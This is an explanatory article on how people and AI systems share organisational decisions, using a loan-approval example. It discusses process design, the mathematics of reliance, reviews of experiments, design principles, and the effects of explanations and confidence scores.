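# Human-AI collaboration in organisational decisions: the design of the AI and the design of the joint process

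## What sharing a decision with AI means

In human-AI collaboration on decisions, an AI system and a person both contribute to a choice that an organisation acts on. The AI predicts something, recommends an option or drafts a text, and a person usually makes the final decision. Hospitals, employers, child-welfare agencies and retailers all make some decisions this way. The hope is that people and software make different mistakes, so that one can correct the other. Often this doesn't happen, and one proposed explanation is that researchers have focused on the AI and given too little attention to how people work with it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and concluded that inventing good processes for combining people and AI may matter as much as inventing better technology.

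### One loan, from application to repayment

Suppose somebody asks a bank for a loan. The bank gathers facts about income, debts and credit history, and an employee checks them. A loan officer estimates the risk that the applicant will not repay, weighs it against the interest the bank would earn, and lends or refuses. If the bank lends, the borrower repays or defaults over the following years, and the bank can then check whether its judgement was good.

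An AI can help with each of these steps. It can read payslips and fill in the file. It can estimate the probability of default, or go further and recommend a decision. The bank can let it settle the clear cases alone and pass the doubtful ones to the officer. This is delegation, which means handing a whole case or sub-task to either the AI or the human. The AI can also draft the refusal letter, and the bank can retrain it on the repayment records.

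Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, simplified this for a pilot study. They recruited 121 people online, who needed no knowledge of lending, and showed them real applications from a lending platform. Participants saw six facts about each application (monthly income, credit score, interest rate, loan amount, months to repay and monthly instalment) and an AI recommendation, then chose to lend or refuse. A working loan officer has more information. For example, she may know from a phone call that the applicant starts a better job next month. Information that the person has and the AI lacks is called contextual information.

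Feedback is the difficult step because, as Jakubik and colleagues point out, people see the outcome only of the option they chose. A lender's records show when a borrower defaults, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so neither the loan officer nor the model can learn from wrongly refusing someone.

### The AI and the process around it

A bank that wants better decisions from this arrangement can change the AI by buying a more accurate model, having it show a probability instead of a bare yes or no, or adding reasons to each recommendation. These are agent features, where the "agent" is the AI system that takes part in the decision. The pilot study varied agent features. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the predicted profit or loss from each option, and a third saw how much weight the model gave to each of the six facts. The file, the order of events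 and the participant's final say stayed the same for every group.

The bank can also keep the AI as it is and change the collaboration process: who does which step, in what order, with what information, who may overrule whom, and who learns how the loan turned out. It could ask the officer to write down her own decision before she sees the AI's recommendation, or require a colleague's signature when she goes against it.

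*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two procedures for using the same AI, drawing on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrest. In the usual procedure, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice either, breaks the tie. The alternative was more accurate by 4.45 percentage points on average.

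That is decent evidence that process matters, with some caveats. Berger and colleagues calculated the result by pairing recorded judgements, so no organisation ran the procedure. The procedure also needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the gain presumably comes from the extra human judgement rather than the new order of steps. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, but it came out ahead overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

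The design of the AI and the design of the joint process sometimes overlap. A notice warning the officer that the AI does badly on self-employed applicants is part of the AI's screen, but it also changes what she knows when she decides.

### Dividing the work and the learning

In 2021 Phanish Puranam, a scholar of organisation design, proposed a typology of such processes. *When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) uses the typology's two main distinctions. The person and the AI can do the same task or different sub-tasks, and they can work in parallel or in sequence. Combining these options gives four arrangements for the loan.

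| | In parallel | In sequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Same task** | The officer and the AI each judge the whole application, and a rule combines their verdicts | The AI recommends a decision; the officer then judges the whole application and decides |
| **Different sub-tasks** | The AI estimates risk from the credit record while the officer assesses the applicant's business plan, and both results count | The AI checks the documents and totals the debts; the officer decides from the finished file |

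The rows pay off for different reasons. Splitting the work helps when each side is better at its own part. Having both do the same task looks wasteful, but two judgements of one question can cancel out each other's errors. Take the tie-breaking procedure, with an AI that is right on 80% of applications and officers who are each right on 75%. If all their errors are independent, three routes lead to a correct decision:

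- The first officer and the AI are both right: 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60.
- The first officer is right, the AI is wrong, and the second officer sides with her colleague: 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.1125.
- The first officer is wrong, the AI is right, and the second officer sides with the AI: 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.15.

The total is about 86%, better than any participant alone, but real errors are less independent than this calculation assumes. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, probably because cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. A loan officer and a model that read the same credit file will make some of the same mistakes. Researchers call it correlation neglect when the officer treats the model's agreement as independent evidence.

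Sharing a decision with AI involves choosing who goes first. Sen and Jakkaraju describe an "AI-first" template, in which the AI produces options or drafts and people select and refine them, as the common default in practice. In their computer simulation, the best joint results came when the AI followed a person who had already done well. When the person had started badly, a second agent that searched at random did better than one that built on the poor start. The simulated "human" and "AI" differ mainly in how they weight past results and how many consecutive decisions they handle, so the results support designing and testing the order, but give any particular bank little reason to reverse its own.

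Puranam's typology also covers learning. If a bank tells the officer how her own risk estimates turned out and scores the model separately on its estimates, the two learn separately. If the bank records only whether the loans they approved together were repaid, neither it nor the officer can tell whose judgement was at fault in a default, and she may abandon a sound habit because of the model's error. They can also learn from each other, if she can look through the model's past estimates and outcomes, or if engineers train the model on her decisions. Even with separate feedback, the division of labour affects what each can learn. For example, an officer who sees only the applications that an AI has passed gets no practice at judging the rest.

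### Augmentation and synergy

Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "better together". Augmentation means the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy, or complementarity, means the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone.

They illustrate the difference with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, or sorted photographs of birds into ten species. The "AI" was a script that answered 22 of every 30 items correctly (73%), although the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate. Its errors clustered in two groups of items. In the bird task, these were pairs of similar-looking wrens and woodpeckers.

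| | AI alone | People alone | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotel reviews** | 73% | 55% | 69% | 69 − 55 = +14 points | 69 − 73 = −4 points |
| **Birds** | 73% | 81% | 90% | 90 − 81 = +9 points | 90 − 81 = +9 points |

So both tasks show augmentation, but only the bird task shows synergy. In the hotel review task, people did much better with the AI than without it, but they would have done better still by copying its answer every time.

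The pair's figures seem to come from participants who also received notes on where the AI tends to fail. Cabrera and colleagues report a confidence interval of 6 to 22 points, centred on 14, for that group's advantage over unaided people on the reviews. The notes helped on the woodpecker task, where participants who saw the AI's answer without them did worse than people with no AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the bird result differed because people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to disbelieve it. That may well be right, but being better than the AI was not enough in the same experiment's third task, classifying satellite images. People alone scored around 90% and the AI again scored 73%, yet adding the AI made no significant difference. The bird result is also fairly fragile, because each group had about 25 people and the gain over unaided people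 only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

Which measure matters depends on what the organisation could do instead. A bank that could let the model decide alone should care about synergy, but if an officer must make the decision, the bank can reasonably ask only whether the model helps her. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the average pair achieved augmentation but not synergy.

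### Reliance in a two-option decision

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the AI's output. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) analyse it mathematically for decisions with two options, such as whether to approve a loan. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. A loan officer's reliance is appropriate when she follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice.

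Say the AI is right with probability *p*, and the officer follows right advice at rate *r* and wrong advice at rate *w*. With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision, so their joint accuracy is

*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*).

Suppose *p* = 0.8, *r* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.6, and the officer decides 100 applications. The AI is right on 80, and she follows 72 of these recommendations and wrongly overrides 8. The AI is wrong on the other 20, and she follows 12 and corrects 8. She makes 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions, the same number the AI would have made alone.

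To beat the AI she has to rescue more decisions than she spoils. Setting the joint accuracy above *p* and rearranging gives

(1 − *p*)(1 − *w*) > *p*(1 − *r*).

For an AI that is right 80% of the time, this means she must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. In the example she is exactly four times as likely (0.4 against 0.1), so the pair only ties with the AI. The required ratio rises quickly with the AI's accuracy, reaching 19 at 95%. At that level, an officer who rejects a tenth of the right recommendations can't match the AI alone, because even if she catches every error, the pair is right only 90.5% of the time.

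The same calculation applies to the hotel reviews. The human-AI pair scored four points below the AI alone, so it must have introduced about four more errors per hundred answers than it corrected. The calculation does not apply to the bird task, because with ten species to choose from, a person can replace one wrong answer with another.

Schoeffer and colleagues also show that the overall rate of following advice is a poor guide to joint accuracy. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time, joint accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad, and so follows both equally often (*r* = *w*), the expected joint accuracy is 58%. When the AI is right more than half the time, such a person can at best match its accuracy, by always following it. *r* and *w* therefore need to be measured separately, as *Supporting Calibrated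 Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends.

Published reliance figures need careful reading because their definitions differ. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) counts only cases in which the person's own recommendation and the AI's differ, on the ground that reliance has no meaning when they agree. Berger and colleagues, who count similarly, found that people who had first disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. These rates differ from *r* and *w*, which also include the many cases where the person would have chosen the AI's answer anyway.

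### Trust is something else

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, distinguishes trust from reliance, though everyday speech would call both trust. Trust is an attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it, while reliance is behaviour that they can observe case by case. An officer may follow a model she distrusts because the queue is long, or overrule one she trusts because she knows the applicant well.

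The failure notes in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment changed how people used the AI but did not significantly change their ratings of trust, helpfulness or willingness to use it again. A survey score is therefore poor evidence that people follow the right advice. The score may also reflect something other than the AI. Jain, Garg and Khera (2022), in *Effective human–AI work design for collaborative decision-making*, surveyed people about different ways of dividing work with an AI colleague, and suggest that distrust may have less to do with working with an AI than with how the work is divided.

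### Reasons to keep a person besides accuracy

An organisation may want an officer involved in a decision even where the AI alone would be more accurate. Berger and colleagues give the usual reasons: the law can hold a human expert to account in a way that it cannot hold an algorithm, the public broadly expects people to check what AI systems produce, and the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. An officer can also make the decision more legitimate, since an applicant may accept a refusal more readily from somebody who can listen to an objection. Vaccaro and colleagues add that in fields such as radiology or bail, a few rare errors can do far more harm than all the others, so a person who prevents those may be worth having even if she lowers average accuracy.

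These reasons all assume that the person actually judges the case. Berger and colleagues warn that people who work under time pressure with an AI they know to be better may come to accept whatever it suggests, and may over time lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes.

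## What design research has studied, and why

Counting the procedures used in experiments is one way to test the claim that researchers neglect the collaboration process. Two reviews make this possible. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), by a team at Johns Hopkins University, classified what people and AI did in 105 studies. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded who made the final decision in the experiments they pooled. Both reviews found a narrow range of procedures, but the counts are weaker evidence of neglect than they appear because the reviews' selection rules excluded some research on process.

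### Seven ways to involve an AI

The Johns Hopkins team searched five databases for studies published between 2013 and June 2023, and screened 3,412 papers. They kept only studies in which people made a complete decision with an AI's help, on a screen or with a virtual assistant, and dropped those that only asked people what they thought of the advice. They recorded the sequence of steps in each study and who did each one. A study that tried two procedures contributed two sequences, so the 105 studies gave 131. The team grouped these into seven recurring patterns, which the table applies to the loan decision.

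| Pattern | What happens with a loan application | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-first assistance** | The officer sees the application and the AI's recommendation together, then decides | 67 |
| **AI-follow assistance** | The officer makes a provisional decision, sees the AI's recommendation, then makes a final one | 28 |
| **Request-driven assistance** | The officer sees the AI's recommendation, or its reasons, only when she asks | 25 |
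| **Secondary assistance** | The AI supplies something short of a recommendation, such as a risk of default, and the officer works out what it means for the decision | 16 |
| **User-guided adjustment** | The officer corrects the AI or changes its inputs, for example to see the prediction for a smaller loan | 9 |
| **Delegation** | The officer hands the application to the AI, or the AI hands it to her | 9 |
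| **Guided dialogue** | The AI asks the officer for one fact after another before it recommends anything | 6 |

The numbers add up to more than 131 because one sequence can contain several patterns. In ten of the AI-first sequences, for instance, people could choose when to request the AI's help. "AI-first" is used more loosely here than in Sen and Jakkaraju's template, and means only that the person sees the AI's answer before forming her own.

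About half the sequences showed the AI's answer from the start. Of these, 81% also included an extra agent feature, such as an explanation or a confidence value, as did 68% of the AI-follow sequences. Researchers were evidently willing to add such features, and mostly added them to these two procedures.

The rarer patterns sometimes gave people less control than their names suggest. Fourteen of the request-driven sequences let people ask for the AI's solution, but only three of those let them decide without asking. People also often delegated without seeing what the AI would choose. In one investment study, they could pick stocks themselves or hand part of their money to the AI, which then made the later choices. Five of the nine delegation sequences came from generic tasks such as classifying images, three from finance and business, and only one from healthcare, where AI-first assistance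 appeared 14 times.

The totals also imply, though the team does not say so, that at least 79 of the 105 studies (three-quarters) kept the sequence of steps fixed and varied something else, if they varied anything. The studies produced 131 sequences, so at most 26 studies can have used more than one. This is better evidence for the claim than the popularity of AI-first assistance, because a study comparing procedures could include AI-first assistance as one of them. Some of the 79 may still have varied another part of the process, such as the information people had.

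The studies hardly examined other parts of the process. Most paired one person with one AI, so they could not test what happens when a colleague has to approve an override. Most also ended when the person decided, and participants never learned what their choices led to.

### Who decides last

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each judged the whole case. Most of these experiments therefore fall into a single cell of Puranam's typology, in which the person and the AI do the same task in sequence. Only 3 of the 106 experiments gave separate sub-tasks to people and AI in advance, and these supplied 4 of the 370 results in the analysis.

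Vaccaro and colleagues think that many of the decision experiments might have had better results if the AI had done only the parts where it was clearly better than people. They also suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and confidence displays, which made no significant difference on average, and more on how to divide the work between people and AI. Three experiments are too few to show that dividing the work helps, so this is only a suggestion about what to study.

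Vaccaro and colleagues' figure of 3 in 106 probably understates how much research there is on divided work. Their analysis included only experiments that reported how well the person did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. An AI that only totals an applicant's debts has no score for the loan decision as a whole, so an experiment with such an AI would usually be left out. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help, and that researchers' choice of topics may not represent how organisations use AI.

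The two reviews also cover some of the same papers, so their agreement is not fully independent. Both stop at June 2023, and both include Cabrera and colleagues' experiment on hotel reviews and birds.

### Building an artefact and evaluating it

The experiments in these reviews mostly test the effect of a feature. Researchers in information systems, the field that studies computing in organisations, often want to produce a working design instead, and many use an approach called design science research. They start from a practical problem, build and evaluate an artefact meant to solve it, and write up design principles that others can reuse. The artefact is often software, but it can also be a method or a procedure, so a researcher could use the approach to design the order in which a loan officer and a model do their work.

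In practice, design research has tended to focus on technology. In *Action Design Research*, Sein and colleagues (2011) criticised existing methods for concentrating on building the artefact, leaving evaluation to a separate later phase, and valuing technological rigour over relevance to organisations. They proposed a variant, action design research, in which researchers build the artefact, introduce it into an organisation and evaluate it all at the same time.

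At the bank, researchers on a conventional project might build a model to predict loan defaults, test it on old loan records and then hand it over. On an action design project, they would give loan officers an early version and revise it while watching how the officers use it. If officers kept phoning applicants to check a fact that the model didn't use, the researchers would find out while they could still change the model.

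### Six principles from a clothing company

*Design principles for artificial intelligence-augmented decision making* (Herath Pathirannehelage, Shrestha and von Krogh, 2025) describes an action design research project at an online clothing company. The researchers built an AI system to support the company's decisions on marketing, customer engagement and product design, and drew general principles from the work. The table sorts these principles as simplified in HEC Lausanne's *Successfully deploying AI in business needs good design principles*, which names the company as the Swiss retailer TBô.

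| Principle | How to achieve it | Agent or process? |
|---|---|---|
| **Align the business model and resources** | Draw up a strategic roadmap | Neither; business strategy |
| **Design for synergy in input, model and output** | Find relevant data, choose a performance measure, compare models, show which inputs matter most, evaluate a prototype | Agent |
| **Design for ethical governance** | Follow regulations, audit the AI, write guiding principles | Mostly oversight of the agent, with some process |
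| **Design for human involvement** | Bring domain experts into the design of the system, make its outputs explainable | Both |
| **Design for continuous learning** | Watch for decline in the model's performance, improve it in rounds | Mostly agent |
| **Design for open knowledge** | Use open-source code, form partnerships | Neither; resources |

"Synergy" in the second principle only means that the data, model and output suit the business.

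The fourth principle comes closest to the collaboration process, since it aims partly to use employees' knowledge in operating the system. But the mechanism listed for it involves experts in designing the system. The list does not specify whether a marketing manager should form her own view before she sees the AI's customer groups, who may overrule a product recommendation, or whether anyone finds out how overruled recommendations would have performed. Sorting the principles involves some judgement, and a reader who counts auditing as authority over the AI could reasonably place the third principle closer to process.

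This is a little surprising given where the project started. Herath Pathirannehelage and colleagues argue that principles for older decision-support software do not carry over to AI, because that software followed fixed rules and left the initiative with people, while AI systems learn, adapt and act on their own. They add that this difference affects autonomy, responsibility and accountability, which all concern the process.

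HEC Lausanne reports that the system improved customer retention, targeting and product design, but gives no figures. The benefits could have come from the AI, better data or changes in how staff worked. The company's co-founder, Allan Perrottet, stressed the daily human work of cleaning and preparing data. The case also shows that the categories "agent" and "process" do not cover everything, because two of the six principles concern strategy and resources. A project can therefore cover much more than the AI and still include little about how people and AI share a decision.

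One company is not enough to represent a field. No review appears to sort design-science papers by whether they are about the AI or the process, so the claim of neglect is based on the counts of experiments above.

### Why the AI gets more attention

Convenience is the best-supported explanation for which designs researchers have studied. The Johns Hopkins team think AI-first assistance is popular because it is a simple way to show the effect of adding AI to a task. They think AI-follow assistance comes second because researchers want to separate the AI's influence from the person's own judgement. The team inferred these reasons without asking the researchers, but other facts about the sample fit them. Of the 108 tasks, 60 used people without expertise in the subject, and 39 of the 105 studies used a simulated AI, as Cabrera and colleagues' experiment did.

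A researcher using lay participants and a scripted AI can add a confidence score to one group's screen in an afternoon. Testing a rule that a second loan officer must approve every override requires two people for each case, and testing whether officers learn from repaid loans requires waiting until loans have had time to be repaid.

Convenience can't be the only reason, because the order of steps is also easy to vary online. In the review's artificial tasks, such as estimating quantities, AI-follow assistance was slightly more common than AI-first, at 8 sequences to 7. In generic tasks, such as classifying pictures or text, AI-first was far more common, at 21 to 2. Both kinds of task are cheap to run with lay participants. The Johns Hopkins team note that developers mostly use the generic tasks to test algorithms. Researchers who borrow a task from AI development may also adopt its focus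 on the model's answer, but this is a guess.

Difficult access to organisations is a plausible reason too, though nobody seems to have measured its effect. The Johns Hopkins team say only that specialists are often hard to recruit in large numbers. Field projects can also be slow. *Symbiotic Co-Evolution in Collaborative Human-Machine Decision Making*, by Döppner, Derckx and Schoder, describes a design science project in the air cargo industry that lasted several years, whereas an online experiment might produce a result in a week.

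Evaluation methods may also steer researchers towards the AI rather than the joint process. Wilson and colleagues (2025, *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*) say that little research deeply blends the strengths of people and computers in decisions. They put this down partly to the usual way of evaluating medical AI, which they say pays too little attention to clinical performance. They cite a review of about 2,200 papers that applied machine learning to covid-19, in which the reviewers judged none of the models they identified to be of potential clinical use. The review supports their complaint about evaluation, but it is poor evidence that researchers neglect the process. The reviewers blamed flawed methods and biases, which would have needed fixing whatever procedure a hospital used with the models.

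*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) shows more clearly how evaluation can shape design advice. It drew 15 candidate principles from earlier research, checked them by applying them to existing AI agents, and removed one that concerned evaluating the design process instead of the agent's behaviour. "Design process" there means how developers work, not how people and AI share a decision. Still, it is hard to test a principle by inspecting finished products if its effects don't appear in them, and this also applies to rules about who may overrule whom.

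The idea that an artefact is easier to publish than a procedure is mostly inference, though Sein and colleagues' complaint gives it some support. According to a notice from the Schöller Forschungszentrum (2024), Abbasi, Parsons and colleagues wrote an editorial about major impediments to publishing design research on AI, so AI artefacts are not easy to publish. Procedures could be harder still, but that comparison is not the editorial's subject.

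A better argument is that vendors have a commercial reason to leave the customer's process alone. A software company can license the same credit model to hundreds of banks, while each bank has its own rules on who signs what. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that systems which require a complete redesign of the process have trouble getting adopted, and that a less advanced system may succeed because it fits existing practice. They offer no sales or adoption data to support this.

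### Process research under other names

Much of the research on process developed in fields that have little to do with AI experiments. From the 1980s onwards, work on group decision support combined software with meeting procedures, for example by having members enter ideas anonymously before anyone discussed them. Collaboration engineering, which developed from that work, designs repeatable procedures that staff can run without a professional facilitator. Research on joint cognitive systems, associated with Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, treats an operator and a machine as one unit and examines how well that unit keeps control of a system such as a power plant.

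Sociotechnical design is older than any of these. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth described British coal mines where new machinery came with a division of labour that broke up small, self-directing teams and harmed both the miners and their work. The tradition that followed aims at joint optimisation, which means designing the technology, people's skills and the organisation of work together.

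Herrmann's *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) applies this tradition to AI. On this view, a well-designed job includes planning, carrying out and checking a whole piece of work, gives people feedback, and does not leave them with only the marginal tasks that a machine can't do. A loan officer who sees only the applications that a model classified with low confidence would have a badly designed job, even if the bank's decisions became more accurate. Herrmann finds that research on human-centred AI mainly considers the individual at a screen and mostly does not treat the organisation systematically.

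Similar complaints date back to at least 2018, when Hemant Jain and colleagues observed in *Information Systems Research* that AI usually gets most of the attention, and argued that designers should give as much to people and computers working together. *The New Dream Team?* (2023), a review of human-AI collaboration from the standpoint of human teamwork, describes the research as scattered across disciplines. This scattering is well documented, but it is harder to establish whether it caused the imbalance in experiments.

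The choice of search terms affects the counts. The Johns Hopkins team included interaction design among their terms, and they concede that their wording may have missed relevant studies that used other language. A researcher trained in sociotechnical design, for example, might write about work systems or job enrichment instead. The search therefore likely missed some of the people who study process most, so the review probably overstates how far research as a whole neglects process.

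### Organisation scholars and newer studies

Scholars of organisations and management study how people and AI share work. Herath Pathirannehelage and colleagues cite, among others, Grønsund and Aanestad's 2020 article on new work arrangements around an algorithm and a 2022 study by Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina of how medical professionals deal with opaque AI in diagnosis. Shrestha and von Krogh, two of the three people who developed the clothing company's principles, had also co-written a 2019 article on decision-making structures for organisations with AI. They plainly knew about the joint process, so ignorance of it is a poor explanation for the principles they arrived at.

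In their 2022 survey, Jain and colleagues compared parallel and sequential arrangements of humans and AI, with and without specialisation. Mayer, Schüll and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Hybrids*, looked for good practices across several cases in organisations. Work in the *Collaboration with Intelligent Systems* track at a January 2026 conference examined how many members of a team should be AI. It concluded that the best mix balances productivity against the coordination losses that arise when AI members are in the majority.

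This objection is sound, and it narrows the claim that research has neglected the joint process. Case studies can show how an arrangement between people and AI came about and how people work within it, but an organisation usually adopts one arrangement at a time, so a case study rarely shows whether another would have worked better. Surveys record which arrangement people prefer. The evidence for neglect is strongest in experiments, few of which have kept the AI the same, changed the procedure and measured the quality of the decisions.

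The counts are also dated. Both stop about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and only about 10% of the results in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis involved creating open-ended content, such as text or images. The Johns Hopkins team excluded robots and most games, and its sample of 105 studies is small relative to the literature. *In the Shadow of Judgment*, a review of research on human-AI decisions from 2016 to 2024, covers 1,493 articles and distinguishes eight roles for AI and six for people. Many of those articles are unlikely to be experiments, so the two totals are not directly comparable, but 105 studies are clearly too few to show what a field of that size has or hasn't examined.

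Researchers still describe the study of the joint process as incomplete. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an agenda for information systems research, lists delegation, the division of responsibilities and process management among the topics that need work.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, by Wang and Lu of Microsoft Research Asia, is the most explicit attempt to put the process at the centre of software design. They argue that current AI tools lack a record of how the shared work is organised more than they lack capability, so users have to keep restating their aims and carrying results from one tool to the next. Their framework puts a process layer between the interface, where people see and steer the work, and the infrastructure of models and tools that carries it out.

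The process layer has five modules. For a loan to a bakery, they might contain the following:

- **Problem space:** the question of whether the bakery can repay over five years, and the assumptions behind it.
- **Workflow:** the order of the checks, and which of them depend on others.
- **Operations:** the available actions, such as running the credit model or phoning the owner.
- **Environment:** the accounts, forecasts and other files that the work uses.
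- **Reflection:** a review of progress, including reasons to change the plan.

Suppose the officer learns that the bakery earns most of its money in summer. She could change the question to whether it can repay on a seasonal schedule, which Wang and Lu call reframing. She could also move the cash-flow forecast ahead of the credit check (reorganisation) or turn her attention to that forecast (reorientation). The AI would work from the same updated record, so she wouldn't have to explain the change again in each tool.

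Wang and Lu use the framework to criticise three kinds of product. A chatbot stores the work only as a linear conversation. A copilot, an assistant built into one application, has access to that application's files but not to information about the wider task. An agent makes its own plan, which they say users cannot then change. This last criticism is too broad for products that let people edit the plan before the agent starts, though it still applies to changes of direction halfway through.

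The framework is conceptual, and Wang and Lu report no experiment with it. They also note that maintaining the record takes effort, that too much structure can distort exploratory work, and that people and AI may disagree about how to reorganise a task. The framework offers less on authority. Wang and Lu treat control as a matter of whether the user or the system takes the initiative in the interface, and none of the five modules is devoted to who may overrule whom. A bank could adopt the whole design and still have to decide whether an officer needs her manager's approval to reject the model's advice.

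Turchi and colleagues cover authority more directly. They say most current work treats combining people and AI as an engineering problem and concentrates on making the AI interpretable, adjusting trust or improving the interface. They instead map six elements of design: the social and organisational setting, assumptions about how people decide, the people involved, the AI's capabilities, the interaction, and evaluation. Designers would ask who has a stake in the decision, including people it affects who have little say, and who controls whom. Evaluators would check whether people still exercise judgement or merely approve what the AI suggests, and whether anyone can trace who contributed what. The map came from workshops and a reading of recent research, so it lists things to consider but does not show which matter most.

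Herrmann's proposal is closer to daily operations. He uses case studies centred on predictive maintenance, where an AI warns that a machine is likely to fail, to derive ten patterns for organising work around AI. In these patterns, specialists may interpret the AI's output together, adapt their workflow and revise the rules for improving the system. Herrmann calls this keeping the organisation in the loop, by analogy with the common advice to keep a human in the loop. Some patterns take more effort than others, and he expects that effort to be most worthwhile in companies that want continuous improvement, so he doesn't recommend one pattern for everybody.

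Design science has begun to build delegation into its principles too. In *A Framework For Designing AI-Supported Literature Reviews Under Varying Agency Roles*, Tavakoligargari, Bertram and von Korflesch (2026) derived nine principles and set out how they apply in three arrangements, where the AI acts under direction, acts autonomously, or delegates. They conclude from a prototype that controlled delegation and human oversight remain essential, especially for interpretation and theory. A prototype can show that an arrangement is feasible, but not that it produces better reviews than another. Arrangements are worth comparing because a procedure that looks sensible can fail in use, as one did in a trial with business teams at a retailer.

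Vaccaro and colleagues propose changes that would make such comparisons easier. They want researchers to agree on benchmark tasks and a classification of procedures, to report results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and to deposit their data and interaction logs in a shared repository. At present most teams use their own platform and materials, so when two experiments with different procedures get different results, it is hard to tell whether the procedure caused the difference.

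## Explanations, confidence scores and the order of advice

In most experiments on reliance, a participant sees a problem and an AI's answer, and then decides. The researchers know the correct answers and often choose when the AI will be wrong, so they can measure separately how often participants follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. A design that raises both rates makes people more deferential, which helps if the AI is much better than they are and does harm if it is worse. When people and the AI are about equally good, a design has to widen the gap between the two rates to improve decisions.

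### Explanations

The case for explanations is that people can check reasons more easily than bare conclusions. A loan officer who learns that the model rejected an applicant because of a missed payment may remember that the bank had lost the payment.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was much more accurate than the people in the studies that seemed to support this. In one study, people working alone correctly classified 51% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made participants defer to the AI, even an explanation they hadn't read, would have raised their scores.

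Bansal and colleagues picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, which the AI got right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, which it got right 65% of the time. Participants judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so copying the AI would not be enough. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

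On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining the answer. The pair therefore achieved synergy, but the explanations did not add to it, and they brought no significant benefit on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

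Highlights chosen by one of the researchers did no better than the software's, so the quality of the explanations doesn't seem to be the main problem. An explanation of this kind supports one answer, and a reader can find it persuasive without checking it. The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with the doubtful advice, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

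Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the reviews the AI got wrong were ones that most people got right unaided, and participants learned after each review whether they had been correct. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious errors and learned to discount the AI. If so, explanations may be safest on tasks where people can already spot most of the AI's errors without them.

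*Enhancing Intuitive Decision-Making and Reliance Through Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), a review of 84 studies, concludes that simple visual highlights prevent overreliance better than complex displays. They may be better than complex displays, but the simple highlights that Bansal and colleagues used still made people accept more wrong advice about beer reviews.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence had risen. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so participants were still rejecting a lot of good advice.

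Explanations are an agent feature, and adding them left the process in these experiments unchanged.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score indicates which answers deserve more scrutiny without giving reasons to accept them, so it could in principle help people separate good advice from bad. This works only if the score is accurate, meaning that the AI is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence, and if the person does better than the AI where its confidence is low.

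Suppose a model is 95% confident on 50 loan applications and 60% confident on another 50, and both scores are accurate. A loan officer who copies the model makes 47.5 + 30 = 77.5 correct decisions on average. If she instead follows it on the first 50, decides the rest herself and is right on 75% of those, the total rises to 47.5 + 37.5 = 85. But if she also finds those applications hard and is right on only 55%, the total is 47.5 + 27.5 = 75, which is worse than copying the model, even though she used the score as its designers intended.

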